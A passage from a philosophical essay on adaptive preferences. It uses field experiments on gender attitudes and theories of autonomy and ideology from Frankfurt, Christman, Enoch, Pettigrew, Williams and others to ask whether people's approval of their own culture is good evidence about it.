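Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All you need is cable TV?*, reanalysed the data and mostly reproduced these results. But they found no effect on women without education, and questioned whether the sample was large enough. They also objected to how Jensen and Oster had combined women's answers about beating into an index, which had six components according to the World Bank's development blog. The method matters because a woman who used to accept five reasons for beating a wife and now accepts three has changed a good deal if we count reasons, but not at all if we ask whether she accepts any. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones used an index they thought made more theoretical sense, they found a smaller effect on attitudes to violence. They also reported errors in the figures for school enrolment.

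Jensen and Oster published a response, and the dispute is partly about which groups of women to examine separately. 3ie, which supported the reanalysis, reports the especially odd finding that cable increased women's autonomy specifically in households that did not own a television. These women may have watched at a neighbour's house or picked up new ideas from people who watched.

The missing effect on uneducated women matters because they are the group most like the people Sen and Nussbaum describe. If cable really had no effect on them, a glimpse of other lives may not be enough to undo adaptation in the most deprived people. Or they may have found the women on television too unlike themselves to learn from, or the sample may have been too small to detect a change. Cable brought rural women's answers closer to urban attitudes, but it could also have taught them what educated visitors like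 to hear. The longer gaps between births are harder to explain this way.

A randomised experiment in Haryana avoids the problem of villages that were already changing. Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2022), in *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes*, evaluated a school programme in which boys and girls discussed gender equality in class. The study covered 14,809 students, who were about twelve years old at the start. The programme made their attitudes more favourable to equality by 0.18 standard deviations, equivalent to converting 16 per cent of the regressive attitudes. The effect was still there two years after the programme ended.

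Students also said that they behaved more equally, but two measures of their behavior gave only weak evidence of this. This leaves some doubt about how much they had changed, since students who have spent years discussing equality know which answers their teachers want. Those who still gave these answers two years later may have come to believe them, or may only have remembered them. Even if the change was sincere, it does not show that the old attitudes were adaptive preferences in Elster's sense, because a boy who thinks his sister should stay at home has not given up anything he wanted.

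Adults in Saudi Arabia changed their behaviour without first having to change their minds. According to J-PAL's *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*, women there were expected to get a male guardian's approval before taking a job, and fewer than 15 per cent of women over fifteen were in the labour market in 2017. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied 500 young married men. The vast majority privately supported letting women work outside the home, but they substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed with them.

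Bursztyn and colleagues then told some of the men, chosen at random, what the others really thought. These men became more willing to sign up for a service that would match their wives with jobs, even though signing up had a cost. Four months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home. In a separate experiment with a local company, women who learned the real level of support were more likely to switch from a job they could do at home to one outside it.

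Most of these men had evidently not come to approve of so few Saudi women working, although an observer who saw only how few worked might have concluded that Saudis had. The men were going along with what they thought everybody else believed, and learning a single fact changed what some of them did. The women in the company experiment responded to the same fact, so some of those who stayed at home had presumably been making the best of a norm they disliked or feared.

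*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* put the same questions to male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh and largely confirmed that they underestimated support for women working. But the pattern was markedly different for questions about how a mother's job affects her family. A man can approve of women working in general and still have doubts about what it would mean at home, so the private opinion an interviewer uncovers depends on the question.

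### How much approval adaptation could explain

The experiments can be used to estimate how much adaptation weakens approval as evidence. As an invented example, suppose that without adaptation, 80 per cent of people would approve of a culture that served them well and 30 per cent would approve of one that served them badly. Suppose also that opinions follow a bell curve and that adaptation makes everyone more favourable by the same amount.

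| Shift towards approval | Approve of a good culture | Approve of a bad culture | Confidence that the culture is good, after one member approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| 0.40 standard deviations | 89% | 45% | 66% |
| 2 standard deviations | over 99% | 93% | 52% |

The last column assumes an observer who starts 50 per cent confident. A shift of 0.40, the average that Enisman and colleagues found, weakens approval as evidence but leaves much of its value. Approval becomes nearly useless as evidence only if the shift is several times larger. Of the results described above, only the 1983 essay experiment found a shift that large, and Vaidis and colleagues could not reproduce it.

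An upbringing lasts for years rather than the hour of an experiment, so small shifts may accumulate. Parents and teachers also teach approval directly, which can affect children who have never had to give anything up. The table therefore shows how strong a culture's influence would have to be for premise 3 of the original argument to do serious damage, not its actual strength. A culture could quite possibly have that much influence on beliefs that nobody in the community questions.

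Most of these studies report averages, which makes it harder to tell how common adaptation is. An average shift of 0.40 could mean that nearly everyone changes a little or that a minority changes a lot. The difference matters when judging a particular person's testimony. If only a minority adapts, most individual approval is sound, and the task is to identify the people whose approval is not.

The studies also differ in how well they distinguish a change in what people want from a change in what they say they want. Laurin's field studies and the German surveys rely on what people reported. Johansson's participants went on to choose differently, which is better evidence that their preferences had changed, although the choice was only between faces. The Saudi men gave something up to act on opinions they had held all along, so mostly their public behaviour, not their opinions, had adjusted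 to the norm. Where researchers could compare private opinion with public behaviour, some apparent adaptation turned out to be people keeping their disagreement to themselves.

Adaptation seems to be reversible when the loss is recent. People who dismissed success after failing still enjoyed it when they later succeeded, and people resisted a restriction when they thought it might not go ahead. These results support Elster's expectation that resignation fades once the option returns. But everyone in those experiments already knew what they stood to lose. For people deprived since childhood, the evidence comes mainly from programmes and broadcasts that offered new standards along with new information. When their attitudes change, they may have recovered a want that their circumstances had suppressed or acquired a new one from the programme or broadcast.

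## When is an endorsed preference a person's own?

A careful interviewer can establish that a woman means what she says. But if she sincerely wants something only because other people taught her to want it, it is unclear whether her approval is her own. Philosophers discuss this as a problem of autonomy, or self-government.

A recurring example in this debate goes back to Khader and is central to Enoch's account of autonomy. A woman lives in a community where wives commonly go short of food for the sake of their husbands and sons. Her own family has plenty, but she eats too little to stay healthy so that her husband can eat more than he needs, and she fully approves of doing so. Suppose she is proud of the sacrifice, defends it to anyone who questions it, and would continue even if nobody would blame her for stopping. This last detail rules out the kind of bargain Narayan described, in which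 a woman goes along with a custom for what she gets in return.

Enoch distinguishes two values that people mean by autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word on a matter that concerns you, and nonalienation is living by your own deep commitments. A friend who hides a smoker's cigarettes may bring his life closer to his commitments, but she overrides his sovereignty. The woman who eats too little is sovereign because she has the last word on what she eats. Philosophers disagree about whether the commitment she lives by is her own.

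The woman meets the least demanding standards of autonomy, unless hunger has already affected her mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Narayan would count a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious mental impairment or outright coercion. Sarah Buss holds that people govern themselves unless something like intense pain, fatigue or depression distorts their reasoning. A low threshold suits Narayan's aim of limiting the state's power to interfere with voluntary choices, but it is less useful for deciding how much weight to give someone's approval, because almost every adult meets it.

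### Wanting to want it

In the 1970s, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed a more demanding test, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* treats as the start of the modern debate. On their view, a want is a person's own if she also has a higher-order want to act on it. A smoker's craving is his own if he is glad to be a smoker, but not fully his own if he wishes he did not have it. Frankfurt requires the person to identify with the want wholeheartedly, but the higher-order want can have any origin.

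By this test, the woman's preference is her own, because she wants her husband to eat more, wants to be a wife who wants this, and has no reservations about either. She meets the test better than a neighbour who makes the same sacrifice with some resentment. Enoch thinks this ranking is backwards. The neighbour's resentment shows that the community has not fully shaped her, while the woman's lack of resentment may only show how deeply she is oppressed.

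Marilyn Friedman's example of the obedient wife, which Colburn used against Elster, is also a problem for Frankfurt. Part of her wants to skip the dishes, but she wants not to want that. Frankfurt's theory counts her wish to be obedient as her own, but not her wish to skip the dishes. Yet she learned to value obedience from the people who benefit from it, and her wish to skip the dishes may be the one desire they did not shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains the general objection that oppression can taint a person's reflective judgments as much as her everyday decisions.

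The theory also faces a regress. If a want needs approval from a higher want, that higher want seems to need approval from a still higher one. Frankfurt replied that the series can end when a person commits herself without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. This is a fair description of how people make up their minds, but a thorough upbringing can leave someone seeing no reason to deliberate, and so could a hypnotist who implanted the whole set of wants.

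Friedman's own solution was to drop the hierarchy and require a person's wants at every level to fit together. The obedient wife's preference then fails the test, because her reluctance counts as much as her ideal. The self-starving woman is a harder case, because Enoch specifies that no part of her resists. She presumably gets hungry, but so does anyone who fasts for religious reasons, and hunger alone is not an objection to fasting.

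Enoch also considers a bleak reply on Frankfurt's behalf. If no part of the woman objects to the custom, she has no self left for it to violate. Her sacrifice may be unfair or bad for her, but it is as much her own as anyone's actions are theirs. Enoch would accept this reply only as a last resort, since it would mean oppression had succeeded completely.

Friedman later moved closer to Frankfurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her view that a woman who stays with a violent husband can be autonomous if she stays because of religious or moral ideas about marriage that she really cares about. Friedman adds that reflection under coercion is less likely to reveal what someone really cares about, and that women who stay for these reasons are less autonomous than women who reject the norms that devalue their autonomy. On this view, the self-starving woman could pass a minimum threshold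 for autonomy without being fully autonomous. But to apply the view to her, we would need a way to tell what she really cares about from what others have taught her to care about.

Diana Meyers considers people's skills as well as whether they approve of their preferences. She thinks autonomous people have to be good at discovering, defining and directing themselves, and that upbringing can develop some of these skills and stunt others. A girl may learn to make particular decisions very well without ever considering whether to marry. The self-starving woman might be very good at managing the household's food but never have considered whether she is entitled to an equal share.

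Meyers draws on education programmes about female genital cutting that exercised women's imagination. One asked participants to picture the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. If the self-starving woman cannot picture a good wife who eats her fill, she lacks a skill, and we can say so without calling her sacrifice wrong. But if she can picture such a wife clearly and still prefers to go hungry, Meyers has to count her preference as her own.

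### Approving of how one came to want it

The hypnotist example suggests that a want's history matters. The philosopher John Christman made that history central to his account of autonomy. In his 1991 version, a desire is authentically a person's own if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. In his 2009 version, she is alienated from a desire, and it is not her own, if she would judge it negatively or feel repelled by it after reflecting critically on the process that led to it.

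The later version handles most cases of hypnosis, since people would generally be dismayed to find that a stranger had planted their ambitions. It also better accounts for people who dislike how they came to want something but are glad that they want it, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as a difficulty for the earlier version. For example, a violinist whose parents forced her to practise may have fought them every evening but now love playing.

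Suppose somebody tells the self-starving woman her own history. Her mother praised her for leaving food on her plate. The neighbours gossiped about a wife who served herself first. If she had grown up two valleys away, she would have expected her share. She agrees that all this is true and replies that her mother raised her well. She is not alienated from her preference, so by Christman's test it is her own. Colburn's idea of covert influence gives the same result, because learning where the preference came from does not weaken it.

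Paul Benson objected to Christman's test using a less extreme case. An eighteen-year-old student has many friends and excels in her studies, but feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look". She spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, cosmetics and figure. According to Benson, she has so deeply absorbed the idea that a woman's worth depends on her appearance that there is no reason to think she would have resisted it if she had been aware of absorbing it. To resist a standard, a child usually needs another standard to compare it with. The second premise of the original argument, that people reflect on their culture with standards the culture supplied, therefore also applies to reflection on one's own past.

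Christman allows that oppressed people can be autonomous. In his encyclopedia entry, he warns that if we deny autonomy to people who freely choose severely restricted lives, we reserve the word for ways of life that are acceptable from one political point of view. People use autonomy to decide who may speak for themselves and who needs protection from their own choices. But he distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have and which entitles them to speak for themselves, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody fully achieves. We can therefore doubt that someone's preference is fully their own and still let them speak for themselves.

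### Wants that cannot be autonomous

Perhaps the problem is what she wants. On theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls strongly substantive, nobody can autonomously want certain things, such as to be a slave or to be subservient. Anita Superson defends such a theory, though Enoch notes that she presents its limits as requirements of rationality, not morality. On such a view, the woman might be reasoning badly when she gives her own health less weight than her husband's second helping. Natalie Stoljar has defended the intuition that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous, and by that standard the woman's preference is not autonomous either.

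Susan Wolf's theory shows why someone might think that harmony among a person's wants is not enough. She imagines JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up admiring his father and adopts his values. JoJo does what he wants and approves of wanting it. Wolf denies that he is free or morally responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong. The self-starving woman's upbringing may similarly have left her unable to see that her health matters as much as anyone else's. If so, she will never recognize the strongest reason against her sacrifice, however long she reflects. But an observer must already know that her health matters equally to diagnose her as unable to see it.

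The first of Enoch's three reasons for rejecting theories based on content is that people can use unjust means to improve someone's preferences. If officials brainwashed a cruel man into kindness, his new wants would be good but would hardly be his own. This refutes the claim that good content is enough for autonomy, but not the weaker claim that some content rules autonomy out, which is all a defender of content theories needs.

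Enoch's second reason is more damaging. He imagines a woman who gives up food for her husband out of pure love, in a place where nobody expects this of wives. Her choice may be foolish, but it is hard to see why it would not be her own. His third, related reason is that the self-starving woman's case troubles us largely because her community is oppressive. He therefore thinks we should look at how her preference arose instead of at its content. Pettigrew (2024) makes a similar point in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* about Virginia Woolf's Angel in the House, who took the leg if there was chicken and sat in the draught if there was one. If a man in a fairly equal society became this self-effacing through reflection and a balanced upbringing, we might find him odd and rather admirable, but we would not doubt his autonomy.

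A content theorist could insist that such people are not autonomous either. But that makes it hard to distinguish governing oneself from governing oneself well, a distinction many philosophers think a theory of autonomy should preserve. People are normally free to make bad decisions that are entirely their own.

### Good alternatives at the right time

In *Adaptive preferences and children's options*, Terlazzo tries to use a standard of value without ruling out any preference. On her "indirect substantive" account, a preference is autonomous only if the person developing it had encountered alternatives that were both live and valuable. A live alternative is presumably one the person could seriously have taken up, not just one they had heard of.

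If every wife the woman knew as a girl went hungry, and the only women who ate well were outcasts, her preference for going hungry is not autonomous. But if she grew up among several respectable kinds of marriage, including some in which everybody ate equally, and could have had any of them, the same preference could be autonomous and deserve full deference. Terlazzo thinks this approach shows more respect than a content theory does, because it leaves room for people to reach unusual conclusions by their own moral reasoning.

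She also distinguishes what we owe adults from what we owe children. A government that took her view would respect adults' existing preferences, including adaptive ones, but try to prevent children from forming adaptive preferences. In the case of the self-starving woman, it might not interfere with how she eats but make sure her daughter meets women who live differently.

Someone still has to decide which alternatives were valuable and how live they were. Probably no child has a live chance of growing up in several religions at once, and a community that exposed its children equally to every good way of life might be unable to pass on its own. If Terlazzo requires many alternatives, very few people's deepest commitments will be autonomous, but if she requires only one or two, a culture could meet her standard by offering its girls a choice between marriage and a convent.

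### Preferences that injustice has shaped

Enoch acknowledges his debt to Terlazzo, but judges a preference by whether injustice helped cause it. He thinks a preference has an autonomy deficit if unjust conditions that violated the person's own rights shaped it in the appropriate way, even if she endorses it. The self-starving woman acquired her preference from a social order that routinely wrongs her. Enoch argues that when she acts on it, she is more like a pawn in somebody else's game than the author of her own life.

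The fox in Aesop's fable has no such deficit, because nobody wronged him by putting the grapes out of reach. If someone had taken away grapes that he could reach and was entitled to, and he then stopped wanting grapes, his new preference would be less fully his own, even though he might feel exactly the same about grapes in both cases.

Enoch and Terlazzo disagree about hardship that nobody is to blame for. Suppose a drought leaves a herder with few options, and he comes to want only the little he can have. Terlazzo would find a deficit in autonomy if the herder never had a valuable alternative. Enoch need not find one if there was no injustice and the herder has no higher-order wish to be different. Enoch is describing one way a preference can fall short of autonomy, not defining autonomy, and he accepts that false beliefs and inner conflict may be other ways.

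A preference can be a person's own even if injustice helped cause it. Enoch imagines being kidnapped and held for years in a room with little but a piano. He takes up the piano, comes to love it, and keeps playing after his release. His love of the piano seems fully his own, though a serious wrong caused it. Enoch says that an injustice undermines a preference only if it affects the preference because it is unjust, and that the kidnapping's injustice played no such role. We can check this by imagining the same events without the wrong. A man who spent those years in the same room under a justified quarantine would presumably have come to love the piano too. We cannot remove the wrong from the self-starving woman's case in this way, because any rules that made her go hungry so that others could overeat would be unfair.

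Enoch admits that he has no general account of "the appropriate way", and relies on our ability to recognise an odd causal chain when we see one. But he does say that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a preference is less autonomous if the injustice was worse or played a larger part in producing it. A preference may still be autonomous if some other cause would have produced it without the injustice. For example, if a wife would have gone without food for her family in any society, her preference to do so might be her own even in an unjust one.

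Someone who takes a broad view of injustice will conclude that most people's preferences are less than fully their own. Enoch accepts this and says the problem lies with politics, not with his theory. He also says his diagnosis does not insult the woman, because the fault is in her situation. The diagnosis does not make her less responsible for what she does, nor does it settle whether anyone may interfere, since interfering could still violate her sovereignty.

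People can also make such a preference their own later. Suppose the woman learns that the custom wrongs her and that it gave her the wish to go hungry. She thinks about this for a long time and decides to keep going hungry because she loves her husband. Enoch allows that her preference may now be autonomous. Perhaps it becomes so once she understands the original deficit and its causes and still endorses the preference.

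This allowance is humane and surely necessary, because otherwise nobody could reclaim a value they first learned under oppression. But it brings back the regress that troubled Frankfurt. Enoch thinks the motives behind the later endorsement must not have an autonomy deficit themselves. The woman's idea of what love requires came from the same community as her idea of a fair meal. If it has the same deficit, she has to examine it using some further value. A woman whose community taught her all her values may have no value without that deficit to start from, and Enoch does not say how she could begin.

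### A society that satisfies the wants it creates

The first of Pettigrew's two kinds of objection to Enoch concerns preferences that oppression produces but that seem to be people's own. In one example, a gay man in a severely homophobic society prides himself on solving his problems without help. He faces attacks in the street, police intimidation and insecurity at work, and realises that he cannot end these things alone. So he grudgingly joins an activist group, though he dislikes its commitment to collective action. Over the years he comes to value the shared work, and it becomes part of what gives his life meaning. If he could now end the homophobia single-handedly, he would still choose to do it with his allies. His preference is adaptive, since he formed it because acting alone could not succeed, and oppression caused it directly. But Pettigrew hesitates to say that the man's choices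 are not autonomous.

Pettigrew also imagines a society that credits men with innate moral wisdom. Nobody criticises or restrains boys. Girls have plenty of freedom, but adults correct them when they are selfish, cruel or violent, as most of us think good parents should. The women adapt to these restrictions and grow up with sound values, while the men turn out badly. The society treats women unjustly by regarding them as morally inferior and less fit to govern themselves. Pettigrew is nevertheless reluctant to say that the women's preferences lack autonomy.

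Enoch could answer both examples as he deals with the piano. The activist might have learned to value collective work just as much if a flood had threatened his town and he could not have held it back alone. The girls would have acquired the same values, without any insult to them, if their society had raised its boys the same way. The injustice therefore seems incidental in each case. The activist may also have made his preference his own, since he understood all along what he faced. These replies are good, but they depend almost entirely on the words "in the appropriate way", the least developed part of Enoch's theory.

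Pettigrew also objects that the theory may be circular. He describes a society in which the roles open to women involve caring for others, while those open to men reward the pursuit of their own interests. The women become fairly altruistic and the men fairly self-centred, though neither to an extreme. Nothing they want is bad or irrational in itself. They formed these preferences because their roles would satisfy them, and the roles do so perfectly.

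Pettigrew thinks that to decide whether this society is oppressive, we partly need to know whether the preferences it satisfies are adaptive in the bad way. If its members' preferences are sound and satisfied, we would hesitate to call it oppressive. But on Enoch's account, whether the preferences are sound depends on whether the society that shaped them is oppressive. It is therefore consistent to say either that the society is just and its members' satisfaction counts in its favour, or that it is unjust and their satisfaction is part of the harm it does. Pettigrew thinks there may be no fact about which description is true, which is a stronger claim than that we could not find out.

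Enoch's account is circular only if injustice depends on satisfying the right preferences. He explicitly requires that the injustice not consist in the loss of autonomy it is supposed to explain. He can therefore say that a community wrongs a woman when it makes her go hungry so that her husband can overeat, whatever she thinks about it. Her malnutrition is an independent reason to call the arrangement unjust.

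Pettigrew's altruists and egoists are all healthy and content, so Enoch needs a different reason to condemn their society. He might say that assigning roles by sex is unjust. Cara Addleman suggests another reason in her abstract for the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Annual Conference 2026*. She holds that it is unjust for some social groups to have disproportionate influence over how adaptive preferences form, and calls this second-order domination. She compares such groups to a benevolent monarch who stops citizens from dominating one another but dominates them all herself. By this standard, Pettigrew's society is unjust if men largely designed its roles, even though everyone is satisfied, but it may not be if the roles developed with no group in control.

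Both answers rely on a view of justice that the society's members may not share. A culture that feeds and protects people while teaching them to want the lives it offers is much closer to Pettigrew's society than to the self-starving woman's village. We must therefore judge such a culture by some other means before we can use Enoch's theory to decide whether its members' approval is autonomous, so using the result as evidence about the culture would be circular.

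### How the pressure works

In later work, Pettigrew turns from whether injustice shaped a preference to how it did so. Consent normally makes it permissible for one person to do something to another that would otherwise be wrong, but consent given under threat does not. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, Pettigrew (2026) argues that consent can also be less than fully effective when it comes from a sincere preference that formed under unjust social pressure, but only if the preference formed by certain mechanisms.

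One of these is fear of sanction. In a post with the same title on the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew describes a host who offers a guest an ornament from his bookshelf. The host's family punished him whenever he wanted something for himself, so he now always wants other people to have what they would like. His generosity is real, because becoming generous was safer than pretending, when a slip could have led to punishment. Pettigrew thinks it would be somewhat wrong for the guest to take the ornament, though not as wrong as taking it by threats.

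A lack of information can also shape a person's preferences. A patient agrees to surgery that may cure her or kill her. Without it, she will become too ill to work. Her schooling, her parents and every film and novel she knows have taught her that only a productive life is worth living. She comes to believe this, and the belief becomes a personal preference. Her consent, too, is less than fully effective.

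The Blog of the APA contrasts these two people with Holt, who has never wanted children. Holt's society punishes childless people in many ways and Holt's partner adds to the pressure, so Holt gives in and has a child. Raising the child requires close attention. Holt once found pretend games dull but comes to see them as a way of forming a bond. Correcting the child once looked authoritarian, but Holt comes to see it as helping the child find out who it wants to be. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective. He compares Holt with a woman in the philosopher Iris Murdoch's example, who first thinks her daughter-in-law unpolished and undignified, but after thinking about her more carefully finds her refreshingly simple and spontaneous.

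Pettigrew explains the difference by how much room people have to make up their own minds. Threats leave a person little room to decide what to value. Depriving her of information may leave her free to decide but takes away resources for doing so, such as knowledge of other ways to think. A person who has to spend time with something can still reach her own view of it.

This helps with the self-starving woman because her approval could have more than one source. She may have learned to love going hungry because girls who took food were beaten, or because nobody told her that a good wife could eat her fill. But years of cooking may also have taught her to enjoy feeding people. That enjoyment could be her own even if the belief that she should go hungry is not. Close attention to her own weakness and her husband's excess would probably not make the arrangement look better to her, so attention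 alone is unlikely to explain her whole preference.

It can be hard, however, to tell attention from rationalisation. Holt cannot give the child back and would be miserable if the games kept seeming dull, so Holt has a strong motive to discover unsuspected merits in parenthood. Holt may have seen what was good about raising a child, or may have needed to find something good about it, which is the wrong kind of reason to change one's mind. Murdoch's mother-in-law is a better example of attention, because she is not stuck with her daughter-in-law in the way that Holt is stuck with the child. To judge whether Holt learned something, we might look at whether Holt still notices the tedious parts of parenthood and can see why someone else would refuse it.

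### The verdicts compared

| What makes a preference one's own | Is the self-starving woman's preference her own? | Main cost | Does it need an independent account of injustice or value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her higher-order wants approve of it. | Yes | A thorough upbringing can produce the approval. | No |
| She would not reject it if she reflected on its history. | Yes, if her history does not put her off it. | Her upbringing also shapes how she reacts to the history. | No |
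| It is not a want of a kind that rules out autonomy. | No | Nobody could make such a sacrifice autonomously, even out of love. | Yes, to say which wants are ruled out |
| She had live and valuable alternatives when she formed it. | No, if all the wives she knew as a girl went hungry. | It is unclear how many alternatives are enough. | Yes, to say which alternatives were valuable |
| Injustice to her did not shape it in the appropriate way. | No, unless she has since made it her own. | Nobody has explained "the appropriate way". | Yes, to say what is unjust |
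| Unjust pressure did not produce it through fear or starved information. | Probably not | Attention is hard to distinguish from rationalisation. | Yes, to say which pressures are unjust |

The theories that need no independent account of injustice or value accept the woman's preference as her own, because they rely on her own responses, which her upbringing has shaped. All the theories that can reject her preference rely on a judgment she might dispute. Similarly, Nussbaum found that in attempts to repair welfarism, every procedure that removed the troubling preferences relied on values of its own.

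None of these theories treats adaptation itself as the fault. Enoch's musician adapted when she came to prefer philosophy to composing, but no injustice shaped her preference, so his criterion does not count against it. He leaves open whether living by such a preference fully realises the value of nonalienation. The philosopher Dale Dorsey goes further and calls adaptive preferences a red herring, claiming that if such a preference is bad, something other than adaptation explains why. Two women might eat equally little for their husbands' sake, one because she adapted to a custom and the other because she has always been self-sacrificing. If going hungry is bad for them, it is bad for both for the same reason. If only one of them has a preference that is less than fully her own, the explanation will be injustice, fear or ignorance, any of which can affect people who have not adapted to anything.

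Dorsey seems to be right about what makes a preference bad, but adaptation can still affect what other people can infer from a preference. If the woman would have come to approve of any share of food her community gave her, her approval is no evidence that her share is fair, even if the approval is entirely her own. And the neighbour whose resentment Frankfurt would count against her may have noticed something true about the custom.

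## Can people judge the culture that formed their judgement?

The woman who goes hungry for her husband approves of a single custom, but a man who approves of his whole culture also approves of the standards by which he judges it. If a visitor asks him whether his people raise their children well, he may answer that the children are respectful and never contradict their elders. He is probably right about that, but his people also taught him that well-raised children behave this way.

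Critics could object that his answer doesn't justify the elders' authority, since the elders taught him to give it. They could also object that his answer is poor evidence that his people raise children well. These objections are easy to confuse because both depend on where his approval came from, but one can be right even if the other is wrong.

### Power that produces its own acceptance

The philosopher Bernard Williams argues in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that a state which claims authority over people owes each of them a justification of its power, and that its ability to coerce them is not a justification. Because power can also drill people into accepting it, he endorses what he calls the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance.

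Geoffrey Hawthorn, who edited Williams's essays, states the principle for groups. A powerful group tells a story to justify its advantages, and at least professes to believe it. If weaker people accept the story only because of the group's power over them, their acceptance does not make the arrangement legitimate.

The principle discounts only people's acceptance of the story. The story might still be true, or the arrangement might have some other justification. Williams thinks justifications of inequality by race or gender are easy cases, but this is partly because he considers them false, or irrelevant by everyone's standards. The principle is harder to apply to a community whose young people defer to the old because they have learned that age brings wisdom, which is sometimes true.

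Williams recognises that it is hard to say what it means for power to have "produced" the acceptance. It must mean more than that power was one of the causes. States force children to go to school, where they learn arithmetic and learn that courts are better than feuds. If that were enough to invalidate their acceptance of courts, no country with compulsory schooling could have a legitimate court.

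In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams concludes that if someone discovers that the sole reason she accepts a moral claim is that somebody's power made her accept it, she has no reason to go on accepting it. The word "sole" makes the principle much easier to defend, but it also means the principle will rarely apply. A wife who learned obedience from people with power over her will usually have noticed some advantage in it, such as a quieter household.

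In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Aytac (2022) interprets the principle as a ban on a kind of circular reasoning, in which people believe the system is just because their instructors tell them so, and trust their instructors because the system has taught them to. The test is whether they have any independent way to assess the instructors. This reading is the most useful because it depends on what supports the belief now, not on who first taught it. A child can check her multiplication by counting rows of beans, but a peasant who has heard only from the king's priests that God chose the king has no way to check the claim. Many beliefs about a way of life fall in between. A girl whose elders tell her that obedient wives are the happiest can look at the marriages around her, but if every wife in the village obeys, she has nothing to compare them with.

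Aytac also argues that the principle does not fit the rest of Williams's theory. Williams was a political realist, who wanted to derive standards for politics from politics itself and not from a prior moral theory. His central distinction is between ruling people and merely dominating them, and the principle is supposed to expose domination that looks like consent. Aytac describes a ruler who discriminates against one group, the outsiders, which leads everyone else, the insiders, to share an identity with the ruler. The insiders accept the ruler's claim to authority purely out of loyalty. The ruler's power has produced their acceptance, so it does not count under the principle, even though the ruler has coerced only the outsiders.

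To show that influence is not coercion, Aytac compares the insiders to a citizen who learns that the police have arrested an aggressor, feels safer and becomes careless about going out at night. The arrest has led her to underestimate other dangers, but nobody would say that the police dominate her. One might reply that the ruler has deprived the insiders of the ability to judge clearly. Aytac answers that domination requires the dominant side to have something the other side lacks, and this ruler may be just as biased as the insiders. He proposes to disregard people's acceptance only if the power that produced it also acts on them, directly or indirectly. This proposal would still rule out acceptance that depends on school indoctrination or censorship, because censors know what they are hiding.

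The revision may be right about who dominates whom, but it has an uncomfortable result for the outsiders, because their neighbours' bias can now help make the ruler legitimate. Aytac allows that such a state would be only partly legitimate. The original principle is still better for judging evidence. The insiders would presumably accept the ruler's claim however badly the ruler governed, so their acceptance isn't evidence of good government, whether or not anyone dominates them. Much cultural influence likewise creates loyalty that doesn't depend on the facts, without dominating anyone. For example, a grandmother who sings the old songs to a child coerces nobody, but the child may come to love the village whatever it is like.

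### Truth, effects and origin

The principle's name recalls the critical theory of the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who used "ideology" for beliefs and attitudes that help keep an unjust society going. In *Theories of Ideology*, Buchanan and Levinson (2025) summarise the philosopher Raymond Geuss's three ways of criticising an ideology. An epistemic criticism of the belief that women are naturally unfit for public office would be that it is false, or that people formed it without good evidence. A functional criticism would be that the belief keeps women out of power, and perhaps that it survives for that reason. A genetic criticism would concern the belief's origin, for instance that men who feared competition spread it.

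Only the epistemic criticism of a belief bears directly on whether people should hold it. According to a 1982 review of Geuss's book in The New York Review of Books, beliefs can uphold an unjust arrangement without being false, by diverting attention from it. The review gives the British monarchy as a possible example. A belief's origin does not settle whether people should hold it either. If a belief comes from the experience of one class, Geuss thinks this is at best a more or less reliable sign that it presents that class's interest as everybody's.

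Jürgen Habermas, a later member of the Frankfurt School, tried to give the origin of beliefs a larger role. He held that people can rationally acquire beliefs that legitimise their institutions only in what he called the ideal speech situation, a free and unlimited debate where only the better argument sways them. But nobody came to accept their society's political or economic system in this way. According to the review, Habermas thought people keep such beliefs only because they wrongly suppose they acquired them properly. If they understood the coercion involved, they would find the beliefs "reflectively unacceptable".

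Taken literally, this discredits far too many beliefs, since no child debates freely with its parents before learning to share. A more careful version discredits only beliefs that people could not have acquired without coercion and would give up if they realised this. The Parsees' ancestors gave up beef and pork because foreign rulers required it, but people can also adopt such a diet freely, so a Parsee could learn this history and reasonably keep the custom. The careful version applies better to a low-caste man's belief that his own caste deserves contempt, because it is hard to imagine people persuading one another of that as equals.

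Even the careful version has the same weakness as Christman's test for autonomy, because people's upbringing also shapes how they react to learning about that upbringing. Geuss also doubted that people from very different societies, such as "pre-dynastic Egyptians" and ninth-century French serfs, would reach the same conclusions in an ideal debate, or even agree on what counts as coercion. If Geuss was right, one group might, on reflection, reject a belief that another would keep, and Habermas's test could not show which group was correct.

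### From origin to distrust

Anyone who argues from the origin of a belief risks committing the genetic fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a belief must be false because of how people came to hold it. Rosen's *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology* describes a society without scientific astronomy whose members believe that the earth goes round the sun. They hold this true belief for a terrible reason, which is that they identify the sun with their ruler and the earth with his subjects.

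Rosen still thinks that the origins of a belief can matter. Suspicious motives never disprove an idea, but they are relevant when neither logic nor evidence settles the question. If someone's only reason for believing something is that it cheers him up, he should be less confident in it, though he shouldn't therefore believe the opposite. Learning why these people believe that the earth moves gives us reason to ignore their opinions on astronomy, but not to conclude that the earth stands still.

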